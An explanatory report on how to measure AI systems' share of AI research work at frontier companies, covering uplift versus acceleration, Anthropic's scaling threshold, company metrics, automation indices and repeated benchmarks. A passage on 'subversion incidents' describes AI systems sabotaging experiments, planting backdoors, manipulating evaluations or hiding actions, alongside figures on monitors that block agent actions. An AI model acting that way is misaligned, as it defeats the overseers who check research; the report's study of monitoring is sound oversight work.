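# Who should measure how well AI systems do AI research, and why the results are hard to publish

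## What has to be measured and why outsiders see little of it

AI research, often written AI R&D, is the work of designing, training, testing and improving AI models, including the engineering this takes. The companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, now use their own models for part of that work. How much faster this makes them is an open question. It is hard to answer because the companies hold most of the evidence and usually decide what the public sees.

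*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a closed workshop that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, divides AI research roughly into two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve scarce computing power. Research engineers write the code for those experiments, keep them from crashing, fix bugs and put datasets together. The jobs overlap in practice. Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, based on interviews from 2024, sorts researchers' accounts of their work into six areas, two of which (communication, and studying other people's work) belong to both jobs.

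Engineering matters more to AI research than an outsider might guess. RAND, the policy research organisation, pointed out in a 2024 commentary that progress in the industry comes mostly from experiments and much less from theory. Companies test ideas by building many prototypes and seeing which work. So a tool that only writes code and looks after experiments as they run can still matter a great deal.

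Models have helped most with this work so far. Toner and colleagues quote an Anthropic publication in which the company's security engineers feed error logs to Claude Code, its coding tool, and resolve problems three times as fast as when they spent 10 or 15 minutes scanning the logs by hand. One researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks a model does in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of an AI company used internal tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, practice settings where a model learns by trial and reward. Models also filter training data and grade other models' answers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (May 2026) that researchers increasingly have AI systems write the tests and check the code as well.

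These are anecdotes, mostly from people who build the tools, about tasks they picked because the tools do them well. Toner and colleagues also cite a study in which AI slowed software developers down in some cases. Replacing such anecdotes with a measurement requires first deciding what to measure.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Capability on test tasks is what a model can do on a fixed set of problems with known scoring. A well-known measure is the time horizon, published by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes in half of its attempts. According to Import AI, it rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026.

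Automation share is the fraction of research work that AI systems do, under a stated definition of "do". Uplift is how much faster or better a person or team works with AI than without it. Acceleration is how much faster a company's models improve than they did in a stated earlier period, whatever the cause. For example, a company that hired a thousand good researchers might accelerate without any help from AI.

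A small calculation shows how far apart these can be. Suppose a project takes a team 100 days without AI. AI then makes 60 days' worth of the work 12 times faster and leaves the other 40 days as they were. The 60 days shrink to 5, the project takes 45 days, and the whole goes

1 / (0.4 + 0.6/12) = 2.2 times faster.

The 60% and the 12 are illustrative, not measurements. In general, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Once one part of a process becomes fast, the parts that are still slow limit the overall speed.

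So the same project gives a 12-fold speedup on the tasks that AI touches, an automation share of 60% and a 2.2-fold uplift for the team. The automation share is 60% only if work is counted by the hours it took before AI. Counted by the time it takes now, the share is 11%, because the work that AI speeds up takes 5 of the project's 45 days. An automation share is therefore hard to interpret unless the people reporting it say which hours they counted.

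The formula also implies that measuring what the AI still can't do is more useful than measuring how quickly it does the rest. If the AI became infinitely fast at its 60% of the work, the project would still take 40 days, and the speed-up would only reach 2.5. If it stayed at 12 times faster but took on 90% of the work, the speed-up would be 5.7.

Limited computing power can lower the overall speed-up. If 20 of the 60 days counted as coding were actually spent waiting for training runs to finish on the company's chips, only 40 days shrink, the project takes a little over 63 days, and the speed-up falls to about 1.6. It could fall further, because if every team writes experiments faster and the number of chips stays the same, the queue for the chips grows.

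I would not rely too heavily on the formula. Toner and colleagues describe several ways the real process might differ from it.

It treats the list of tasks as fixed. In the "expanding pie" scenario, further progress keeps requiring new kinds of contribution that AI can't make yet, so part of the work always stays slow. In the opposite scenario, each new model takes over more of the work, *p* keeps rising, and a figure of 2.2 is out of date within months.

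Uplift does not translate directly into acceleration. A team that works 2.2 times faster does not necessarily make models improve 2.2 times faster, since the next improvement may be harder to find than the last. The gap can be wide. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model rated themselves around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while METR found the company's models improving only about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers the polls very weak evidence because staff answered with little effort and one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's.

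Low capability doesn't rule out a large speedup either. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology, found that agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) lack the creativity and judgment for such work. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* replies that a company can gain a lot from models that contribute no new ideas, as long as they can turn instructions into working code, guess correctly what a researcher meant, and run experiments while fixing small faults along the way. Both claims can be true. METR (2026) similarly said that the argument in Anthropic's February risk report missed the possibility that research speeds up substantially before AI can do all of it.

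### Why public models and benchmarks are not enough

Outsiders can test any released model, but companies do their research with internal models, which the public cannot use. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October 2026. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that all three are better than anything the public has seen. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds its own successor.)

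Leaving out unreleased models changes the estimate of acceleration. Anthropic estimated its own acceleration at 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate was 1.9, and Infobae attributes the difference to METR's data on unreleased models. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, at a single model, and otherwise continued at the same pace.

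Companies also run their models on a scale that outside testers can't match. Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, puts the difference in computing power at something like 10,000-fold, though that is a loose remark and too rough to plan a study around. A test of one agent on one task reveals little about what a company gets from running a great many at once.

Benchmarks, the standard test sets for models, favour work that is easy to specify and score, which much research is not. Toner and colleagues divide AI research into levels, rising from engineering through conducting experiments and coming up with ideas to strategy and leadership. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two. A realistic test at those levels would need a company's codebase, datasets and records of past experiments. These are proprietary, and public substitutes may end up in a model's training data before it is tested.

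In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, concedes that most research happens inside the leading companies, so outside observers and policymakers struggle to tell how fast progress is speeding up.

### What depends on the answer

Faster research leaves people less time to notice and deal with dangerous capabilities, and research that AI systems do is harder for people to follow. Toner and colleagues worry about the combination, in which research could accelerate greatly in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems go into use.

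Anthropic has tied a safety decision to this measurement. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public framework for managing risks from its models, sets an acceleration threshold, a level of AI-driven speed-up that calls for further steps. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the wording as of November 2026. The first way to meet the threshold requires the pace of progress to double, so that one year brings what would take two at the baseline rate. Anthropic has to compare its pace both with what it would expect without significant AI contributions and with the fastest extended progress it has observed without them. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration. A company can also meet the threshold with a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers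 at competitive cost.

"Progress" here means progress in the models. An earlier version could be read as setting the threshold at a doubling of researchers' productivity, but Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of policy changes that it ruled out that reading in April. The team in the example above would therefore not meet the threshold on its uplift of 2.2 alone. A doubling that came entirely from more chips would not meet it either. Whoever checks the threshold needs a measure of acceleration, an estimate of how much of it AI caused, and a forecast.

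Anthropic will count a doubling that it either observes or expects. On November 10, 2026, it announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner notes that the public doesn't have enough of the forecasting evidence to judge the determination. Anthropic, which has the best data, also admitted in its filings that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened.

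GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that, under version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic commits to pursue the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap if the threshold is met. Meeting the threshold does not oblige the company to stop. Its plans include recording critical AI development activity and using AI to search those records for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems.

In January 2026, Toner and colleagues wrote that public evidence on all this depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. In September, Cotra (2026) argued more broadly in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that someone has to produce far more concrete evidence about the risk of losing control of AI before anyone can verify companies' claims. Possibly nobody was running sustained experiments on AI or robotics research that repeated the same tasks and scoring on successive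 models, though METR's time horizon series already comes close for software tasks. The absence of such experiments is hard to confirm because a company could run them without telling anyone.

Companies have since published their own figures, and METR has completed one study from inside a company. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The researchers at AI as Normal Technology plan to regularly repeat their tests of agents on open-ended AI research, which would fill part of the gap for AI research but not the gap for robotics.

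## Tracking AI's share of research work from company records

A company that wants to know how much of its research AI does can start with its existing records of chip spending, which jobs run on those chips, and who reviewed which piece of code. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) sets out 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. Five require experiments on AI systems, two are staff surveys, and the other seven draw on information about a company's operations and organisation.

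Several of the metrics concern what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Oversight here means that people understand the research process and use that understanding to control it, for example by checking AI-written code for errors. Automation could widen the gap, because agents may produce more work than people can check. It could also narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs and can take over routine work from the people who do the checking. A company that tracked only AI's share of the work wouldn't know whether the gap was widening or narrowing.

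### What goes into the main metrics

The capital share of research spending is the easiest measure to calculate. It is spending on research computing divided by all research spending, including salaries. The company already tracks both numbers for its budget and taxes. If AI takes over people's work, the share should rise.

The capital share of research spending can also change for reasons other than AI taking over people's work. Suppose a company spends $6 billion a year on computing for research and $2 billion on staff and everything else, a capital share of 75%. If it doubles its computing to train a bigger model, the share rises to 86%. If the price of computing then halves, the share falls back to 75%. The division of work between people and AI could stay the same throughout.

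Chan and colleagues suggest reading the capital share together with a breakdown of what the computing is for. A company's chips train new models, run experiments and evaluations, serve customers, and run the models that its own staff use (internal inference). If internal inference grows faster than the computing that serves customers, the cause is probably more automated research and not just company growth. Companies track their computing closely, but someone has to label each job by its purpose, and two companies may label the same job differently. A more efficient model can also do the same research with less computing, which would look like a drop in automation.

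OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes a small example of such a breakdown. On August 7, OpenAI restricted research on its Astra model to more secure environments after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the allocation of GPUs (the chips that do the computing) to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Most of that computing moved to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the drop.

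A reader can also use these percentages to estimate Astra's share of the GPUs. If the 17.2% rise for other models equals 85% of Astra's 59.2% fall, the other models must have had about 2.9 times as many GPUs as Astra beforehand. That leaves Astra with roughly a quarter of the total for this kind of training. Competitors can do the same calculation, which helps explain why Chan and colleagues rate breakdowns of computing use as highly sensitive.

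Researchers' time is harder to record. Chan and colleagues propose software that monitors a researcher's screen and classifies the work into activities such as writing code, designing experiments, prompting an AI system or reviewing its output. The company would report the median and mean share of time for each activity. A shift from doing the research to directing and reviewing AI would be strong evidence of automation, drawn from real work instead of a benchmark. But the software would miss time spent thinking about a problem on a walk, and it couldn't distinguish an easy hour of review from an exhausting one. Time use also changes with the company's priorities, and staff may not want the software.

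Even so, time tracking is probably worth the trouble, because records of where people still spend their hours are a direct way to find the work that limits the overall speed-up.

HR departments know how many researchers a company employs, on which teams and at what seniority. A falling headcount could mean that AI has replaced some of them, or that funding has run out. Automation may even raise headcount for a long time, because researchers become more valuable while they still do the part of the work that AI can't. Toner and colleagues add that if AI took over research very quickly, a company could sideline its researchers before changing whom it hires and fires. So a stable headcount is only weak evidence that AI isn't taking over research work.

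For oversight, the most direct metric is the proportion of AI-made work found to have defects. A company would randomly sample code changes, data analyses and training-run monitoring logs, and record whether a person reviewed each item, what defects it had, how serious they were and how long they took to find. Much of the work is part human and part AI, so the company first needs a way to label who wrote what. Existing checks may also catch human mistakes better than AI ones, which would make the measured defect rate too low.

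In a subversion incident, an AI system tries to undermine the research itself, for instance by sabotaging an experiment, planting a backdoor (a hidden way in) or manipulating an evaluation. The company would record what the system tried to do, what task it was working on, how much autonomy it had and how staff found out. It would also assess whether the system seemed to be pursuing a goal or had just misunderstood its instructions. A company that monitors twice as many agents will find more incidents even if its models behave as before, so the number of incidents means little without the amount of activity monitored. The count will also be too low if a model is good at hiding what it does.

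Anthropic has published some figures of this kind. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in all. A second system examined transcripts afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review. About 50 of those a week reached a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that one to two transcripts per 1,000 were flagged, which implies that the system examined roughly 50 to 100 million a week.

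A blocked decision may be a blunder or a false alarm, and people see only about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts, so none of these figures is a count of subversion. According to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, OpenAI will instead regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour, starting with six. Readers can't calculate a rate from those six without knowing how much activity they came from.

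Two more metrics deal with AI's authority. For each major decision, such as launching a training run, researchers would fill in a short survey on whether AI generated the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged. They might play down AI's part to protect their reputations. The second metric would be a list of the actions AI systems may take without human approval. Teams already have to decide this, so the list is fairly easy to compile, but required approvals can be a formality in practice.

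Chan and colleagues rated each metric for how feasible it is to collect and how sensitive the results would be:

| Metric | Main source of data | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share of research spending | Accounts | High | Moderate |
| Breakdown of computing | Job records and budgets | Moderate to high | High |
| Headcount and performance | HR records | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
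| Researchers' time | New tracking software | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Defects in AI-made work | Reviews and later bug reports | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Subversion incidents | Monitoring of agents | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| AI in high-stakes decisions | Surveys at sign-off | Low to moderate | High |
| AI permission lists | Each team's access rules | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
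| Staff views on productivity | Regular surveys | High | Low |

The staff survey is the cheapest and least sensitive item, but it can be very weak evidence. METR found that the survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. For some of the more sensitive metrics, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the data confidentially and perhaps release only industry-wide totals.

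They also want companies to compare safety research with research that makes models more capable. If AI speeds up the second much more than the first, a single company-wide figure won't show the difference. Several metrics in the table would allow this comparison if the company breaks them down by team.

### What the CSET workshop would collect

Toner and colleagues' workshop produced its own list of signs to look for inside companies. They marked the signs that seemed especially feasible to collect now and those that seemed especially valuable. Only measurements of research progress and researchers' own impressions got both marks. The size and sophistication of the tasks that staff give to AI were marked only as valuable, and the gap between a company's internal and released models only as feasible.

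The workshop gave neither mark to research spending or employment patterns, but Chan and colleagues recommend capital share and headcount to companies as relatively straightforward places to start. These measures are straightforward, but many other things affect them, so the workshop's lack of enthusiasm seems about right. They make more sense as background for other figures.

Some of the workshop's suggestions go further than anything in the accounts. A company could estimate the fraction of improvements for which an AI system would deserve to be first author. It could compare how much computing goes to experiments designed by people and to those designed by AI, which would show how far managers trust the AI's judgment about what is worth trying. It could also record whether its researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work that AI can't do. If they do, that would support the "expanding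 pie" scenario.

### A standard list of research tasks

All of this is easier if companies agree on what the tasks are. Economists who study automation often use O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 US jobs and the tasks in each. Its closest match to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists". The first task listed for that job, analysing problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, would cover almost anything an AI researcher does.

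Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more detailed list, with over sixty tasks in six categories. The categories follow the research cycle of deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. "Running", for example, is divided into monitoring runs, keeping the hardware healthy and keeping models available to users, each with several tasks. Epoch AI split a task whenever its parts would plausibly be automated at very different times. It also tried to separate tasks that need taste, such as judging whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them.

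Epoch AI then rated how far current AI automates each task, on this scale:

| Level | Name | What AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Marginal | Helps now and then with lookups or polishing |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the calls and joins the pieces |
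| 4 | Leads | Does most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI admits that its ratings are quite subjective. The list also describes how people do research now. AI systems might not need to do some of the listed work, such as writing memos to summarise findings, if they have other ways of communicating with each other. They might also make progress in ways that are nothing like current research, which the list would miss completely.

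Turning the list into one number is also difficult because tasks differ in importance. A simple fraction of tasks automated would give choosing which project to scale up the same weight as maintaining a cluster. If AI led 59 of 60 tasks but the remaining one took up most of the researchers' time, the fraction would be 98%, but the company might hardly be faster.

### How Anthropic arrives at 26%

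Anthropic's R&D Automation Index applies Epoch AI's scale to the company's own work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the index in September 2026, along with the figures on monitoring and a breakdown of computing. Mint reports that Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack and other documentation. Anthropic's own models rated the work.

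The main figure is the share of work at level 4, where Claude "leads". It rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, an increase of about 25 percentage points in half a year. Soni gives the starting point as 1% in March, which is consistent with this. Percentage points are a safer way to describe the rise than a multiple, because when the starting share is near zero, a small difference in it changes the multiple greatly.

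More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above in August and none was at level 5, so at least 64% must have been at level 3. The headline figure therefore depends heavily on where raters draw the line between levels 3 and 4. At level 3 a person combines the pieces the AI made, and at level 4 a person corrects the AI's course. Two honest raters could easily disagree about which level describes the same afternoon's work. Moving a quarter of the level 3 work up one level would have raised the headline figure from 26% to 42%, and moving half of the level 4 work down one level would have lowered it to 13%.

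The border can also exaggerate a trend. If Claude takes over a little more of every task each month, the share at level 4 stays near zero while most tasks are below the border, then rises sharply as many of them cross it at around the same time. The rise since February could therefore reflect either a sudden or a gradual change in what Claude can do. Month-by-month shares for every level would help distinguish the two.

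A sample of written records could also overstate AI's share, especially in the early stages of a project, when ideas matter most. People write on Slack about work that needs discussion, and an idea that a researcher has on the way home may leave no record, while an agent's work leaves many.

The measured share also depends on how each task is weighted. Suppose Claude leads 26 of 100 tasks. If each of those 26 would take a person two hours and each of the other 74 would take eight, Claude leads 26% of the tasks but only 8% of the work in hours.

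Using Claude to rate Claude's work makes the index easy to repeat. According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges that it is risky to have AI systems evaluate AI-generated work and that there are no standard methods for doing so. A model might rate work by similar models too highly. The trend could also change when a new model does the rating, even if the work hasn't changed. Both problems are fairly simple to check for. People could rate a random sample of the same records without seeing the model's ratings, and Anthropic could publish how often the two sets of ratings agree. Whenever it changes the rating model, it could also have the new one rate some old records.

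Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations to monitor metrics like this one, among other things. It also expects the index to shift if companies coordinate to slow development, so a later fall wouldn't necessarily mean that Claude had got worse at research.

### What OpenAI counts

OpenAI reports a set of figures rather than a single index. The figures come from usage logs and automated classifiers, which cover most but not all use of coding agents in its research organisation. OpenAI counts anyone in that organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

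By mid-August 2026, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent computing a day, at the prices outside customers pay. At the 90th percentile, the figure was over $7,000. Fortune (2026) notes that this is more than a tenfold gap, with a few people running many agents and most using them sparingly. An average across the organisation would therefore mostly reflect the heavy users. The figures also depend on OpenAI's prices, so if the company halved them, the same work would count for half as much.

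OpenAI also compares how long agents run with how long people work. In its research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total was below the human total. But an agent that spends eight hours stuck on an error adds as much to this count as one that spends eight hours fixing it.

In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. Fortune describes this as experiments per researcher, but a researcher who runs no experiments wouldn't count as an active experimenter. The two averages would differ more if more researchers ran none.

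The most informative part covers how often agents succeeded at tasks researchers gave them. A classifier, itself an AI agent, judged the outcomes, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July in several groups, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention.

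The success rates may be misleading for two reasons. First, OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't establish, and these may well be the messier ones. Second, researchers choose which tasks to delegate. If they respond to a better model by delegating harder tasks, the success rate can stay flat while the model improves. Sorting tasks by length only partly corrects for this.

OpenAI says that, by its measurements, it has reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intervention figure is consistent with this, since the definition allows for direction, but it suggests that direction is a large part of the job, even on tasks that would take a person less than a day.

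The same figure also shows that companies are hard to compare. At level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, a person supervises the AI and corrects its course. An agent at OpenAI that needed two corrections could therefore count as needing intervention in OpenAI's figures but as "leading" in Anthropic's.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's categories, measuring it in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January and has grown since. Technical help and the monitoring of runs have also grown notably. High-level planning remains a tiny part, but its token count may understate AI's influence on plans, because a suggestion to drop a project takes one sentence, while the project's code may take thousands of lines.

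### Code shares, and why 26%, 50% and 80% can't be ranked

The share of code written by AI is the simplest of the published figures and the most widely repeated. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic accepts into its codebase. Chan and colleagues give a figure of 50% for new code at Google, citing parent company Alphabet's earnings call for the last quarter of 2025.

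| Series | What it counts | Latest figure and period | Who or what rates it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, work that Claude leads | Share of measured AI research work at level 4 | 26%, August 2026 | Anthropic's models | Planned |
| Anthropic, code | Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80%, reported June 2026 | The company | None known |
| Google, code | Share of new code that AI generated | 50%, reported for late 2025 | The company | None known |
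| OpenAI, running time | Agent-workdays per human workday | 3.1, mid-August 2026 | Usage logs | None known |
| OpenAI, experiments | Experiments per active experimenter | Record high, August 2026 | Internal tracking | None known |
| OpenAI, interventions | Share of successful 4–8 hour tasks with at least one intervention | Over half, January to July 2026 | AI classifier | None known |

These percentages measure different things, so they don't establish that Anthropic is ahead of Google on code or that research is harder to automate than coding. Anthropic alone could truthfully put its use of AI in 2026 at 26% by counting work that Claude leads, over 80% by counting code that Claude wrote, or over 90% by counting work in which Claude at least collaborates.

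A company could raise the share of its code that Claude writes without changing the 26%, or the reverse. If an engineer breaks a feature into thirty small requests, has Claude write each piece, and joins them together, Claude may have written 95% of the code, but this is level 3 work and adds nothing to the 26%. A researcher who asks Claude to analyse the results of an experiment and gets back a finished report has given it level 4 work, which may add no merged code.

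The two code shares also differ from each other. Google reports a share of new code and Anthropic a share of merged code, and these measures diverge if people discard much of what AI writes. Google's figure isn't specific to AI research, because the company builds many products unrelated to it. The figures are also dated months apart, in a year when Anthropic's "leads" figure rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months.

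Reports can easily get a denominator wrong even when the company states it. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. For research that AI carried out itself, the share was about 12%. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported these as 6% to 12% of the company's computing going to safety monitoring. But they are shares of two different totals, neither of them all of Anthropic's computing, and safety work is much broader than monitoring. Soni adds that Anthropic considers the figures conservative because, when computing served safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work.

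The last column of the table is nearly empty. METR did study Anthropic from the inside, but its aim was to assess acceleration, which is not in the table. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could hire outside organisations to collect such data by a standard protocol. Even if nobody audited the underlying records, this would be an improvement because it would at least make two companies' figures comparable.

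### Whether the figures measure progress

A sceptic could accept every number in the table and still object that they measure activity rather than progress towards the company's goal of better models. A company could write more code, run more experiments and use more agents without its models improving any faster.

OpenAI largely agrees. It expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind these metrics because research has many possible bottlenecks, and it says that the amount of code is easy to collect but has an uncertain relationship to research progress. On experiments, it points out that its available computing has also grown a lot since 2025. If experiments per person and computing per person both doubled, the agents might have contributed nothing, since people might have used the extra computing to run twice as many experiments anyway. A company could partly address this by also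 reporting experiments per unit of computing, though that figure would rise if people ran smaller experiments.

The code figures have the same problem. In its June 2026 essay "When AI builds itself", Anthropic says its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of this code has become the constraint, which Anthropic calls a textbook case of Amdahl's law. For example, if writing code had been 30% of the work on a project and became eight times faster, the whole project would go only about 1.4 times faster. Even this assumes that all the extra code is useful and takes no extra time to review.

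OpenAI also has some evidence that researchers need less help from other teams, which is a better sign of progress than activity measures such as lines of code. Researchers used to take technical problems to other teams in an internal channel or in office hours. Posts in one of the main channels have declined, several teams have seen fewer people at their office hours, and one has stopped holding them. As far as OpenAI knows, the questions haven't moved to another channel staffed by people. If agents now solve these problems, a bottleneck has shrunk and the staff who answered questions can do other work. However, OpenAI presents part of this as anecdote, and better infrastructure could also explain the decline.

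Compute efficiency comes closer still. Chan and colleagues define it as the yearly reduction in the computing needed to reach a given level of performance. If a company can get the same benchmark score with half the computing it needed last year, efficiency has doubled. Toner and colleagues suggest a similar measure, the computing needed to reach a fixed training loss (a model's error on its training task), and say that some companies have begun to track such changes.

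Efficiency figures don't show whether the best achievable performance is improving. The compute needed to score 50% on a test could keep falling while the best possible score stays at 75%. The figures also don't show what caused a gain. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison between the transformer, the design behind current language models, and the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs about thirty times larger. So a company that buys more chips can get more out of an idea it already had, and its efficiency figures will improve with no contribution from AI researchers, human or artificial.

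Activity figures are still useful as a warning, but the size of a change in them can be misleading. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could do nearly all research tasks while one remaining human task, such as setting the direction, still limited progress. If AI then took over that task, progress might speed up dramatically while the automation figures changed by only a percentage point or two.

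An automation share also can't show whether a company has crossed an acceleration threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The finding that Claude led 26% of the work a month later doesn't help much with that question, because company records don't show how much progress the researchers would have made in the same months without Claude.

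## Running repeated experiments on AI systems that do research

An experiment can supply part of the comparison that company records lack, because whoever runs it decides which work gets help from AI. Testers have used three designs so far: giving each new model the same fixed set of research tasks, handing agents a whole research project and having experts judge the result, and randomly choosing which of people's tasks they may use AI on and which they must do without it. The first two measure capability. Only the randomised trial measures uplift, and none measures acceleration.

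| | Fixed tasks | Whole project | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Clear problems that a program can score | An open question from unpublished research | Real work that people were going to do anyway |
| Human baseline | Skilled people's scores after set numbers of hours | The original researchers' paper | The same people without AI |
| Budget | Fixed time and computing per attempt | Days of running time, thousands of dollars | Whatever the work normally gets |
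| Scoring | Automatic, plus a check for cheating | Expert review | Time taken per task |
| On each new model | Same tasks, same tools | New questions, since the old ones get published | New tasks of the same kind |

The same designs could work for robotics, though real hardware makes every repetition slower.

### Giving every model the same tasks

RE-Bench, which METR first published in late 2024, is an early example of the fixed-task design. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes it as seven machine-learning research engineering problems, with automatic scoring and time limits that allow comparison of agents with human experts.

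Time limits can change how an agent compares with a person. A person may spend the first hour reading the code while an agent tries a dozen changes, so a comparison after one hour favours the agent. After a full day the person may have caught up. Testers will only notice this if they record both scores at several points. Agents also don't always use the time they have. On PostTrainBench, where agents train small language models, the public results for GPT-5.5 include a note that someone had to prompt the agent to continue whenever it stopped early.

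Anthropic runs the same test every time it releases a model. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 sped the code up about 3x on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

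This result is useful mainly for comparing models, because the size of the speed-up depends on how slow the starting code was. If that code leaves the chips idle 98% of the time, a 50-fold speed-up may be possible, whereas an excellent researcher might get only 1.2x out of code that is already well tuned. Anthropic warns readers not to take the 52x as a real-world training speed-up.

Another task in Anthropic's suite, speeding up a kernel (a small program that runs on the chip), has a better human baseline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 equates a 4x speedup on that task with one hour of human effort, 200x with eight hours and 300x with forty. Going from one hour to eight therefore multiplies the speedup by 50, while going from eight to forty multiplies it by only 1.5. A reader given only one reference point could not see how unevenly the speedup grows with effort.

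The training-code task is also becoming less able to distinguish between strong models. In July 2026, Anthropic reported nearly equal scores of 69.61x for Claude Mythos 5 and 68.54x for Opus 5. On a harder version it had built, which starts from code someone has already optimised, Mythos 5 scored 8.36x and Opus 5 scored 14.19x. But the card gives no score on the harder version for Opus 4.7, the older model in the comparison, so the two series of scores can't be connected. Anyone who replaces a task for this reason should run the last few models on both versions while those models are still available.

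The rest of the suite has the same problem. Anthropic originally treated failure on these tasks as a sign that a model lacked the skills to speed up research much. Opus 5 beats the top human thresholds on all but two of them, so the company no longer relies on the suite when it decides whether a model has crossed its threshold. Passing doesn't show that a model can do a researcher's job, and Anthropic says Opus 5 isn't close to replacing its researchers.

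Results on a single task are also noisy. On time-series forecasting, Opus 5 had an error of 5.68, worse than the older Opus 4.7's 4.78, and missed a human threshold that the older model had met. Measuring a trend requires several tasks and several attempts at each.

### What goes wrong with fixed tasks

Some faults in a test only show up once models are good at it. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) re-examined CORE-Bench Hard, a set of 45 tasks in which an agent has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. They read the logs of high-scoring agents and found 15 errors in the tasks, such as wrong reference answers, and 20 tasks with shortcuts, such as a file left over from an earlier run that contained the answer. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to encounter either problem.

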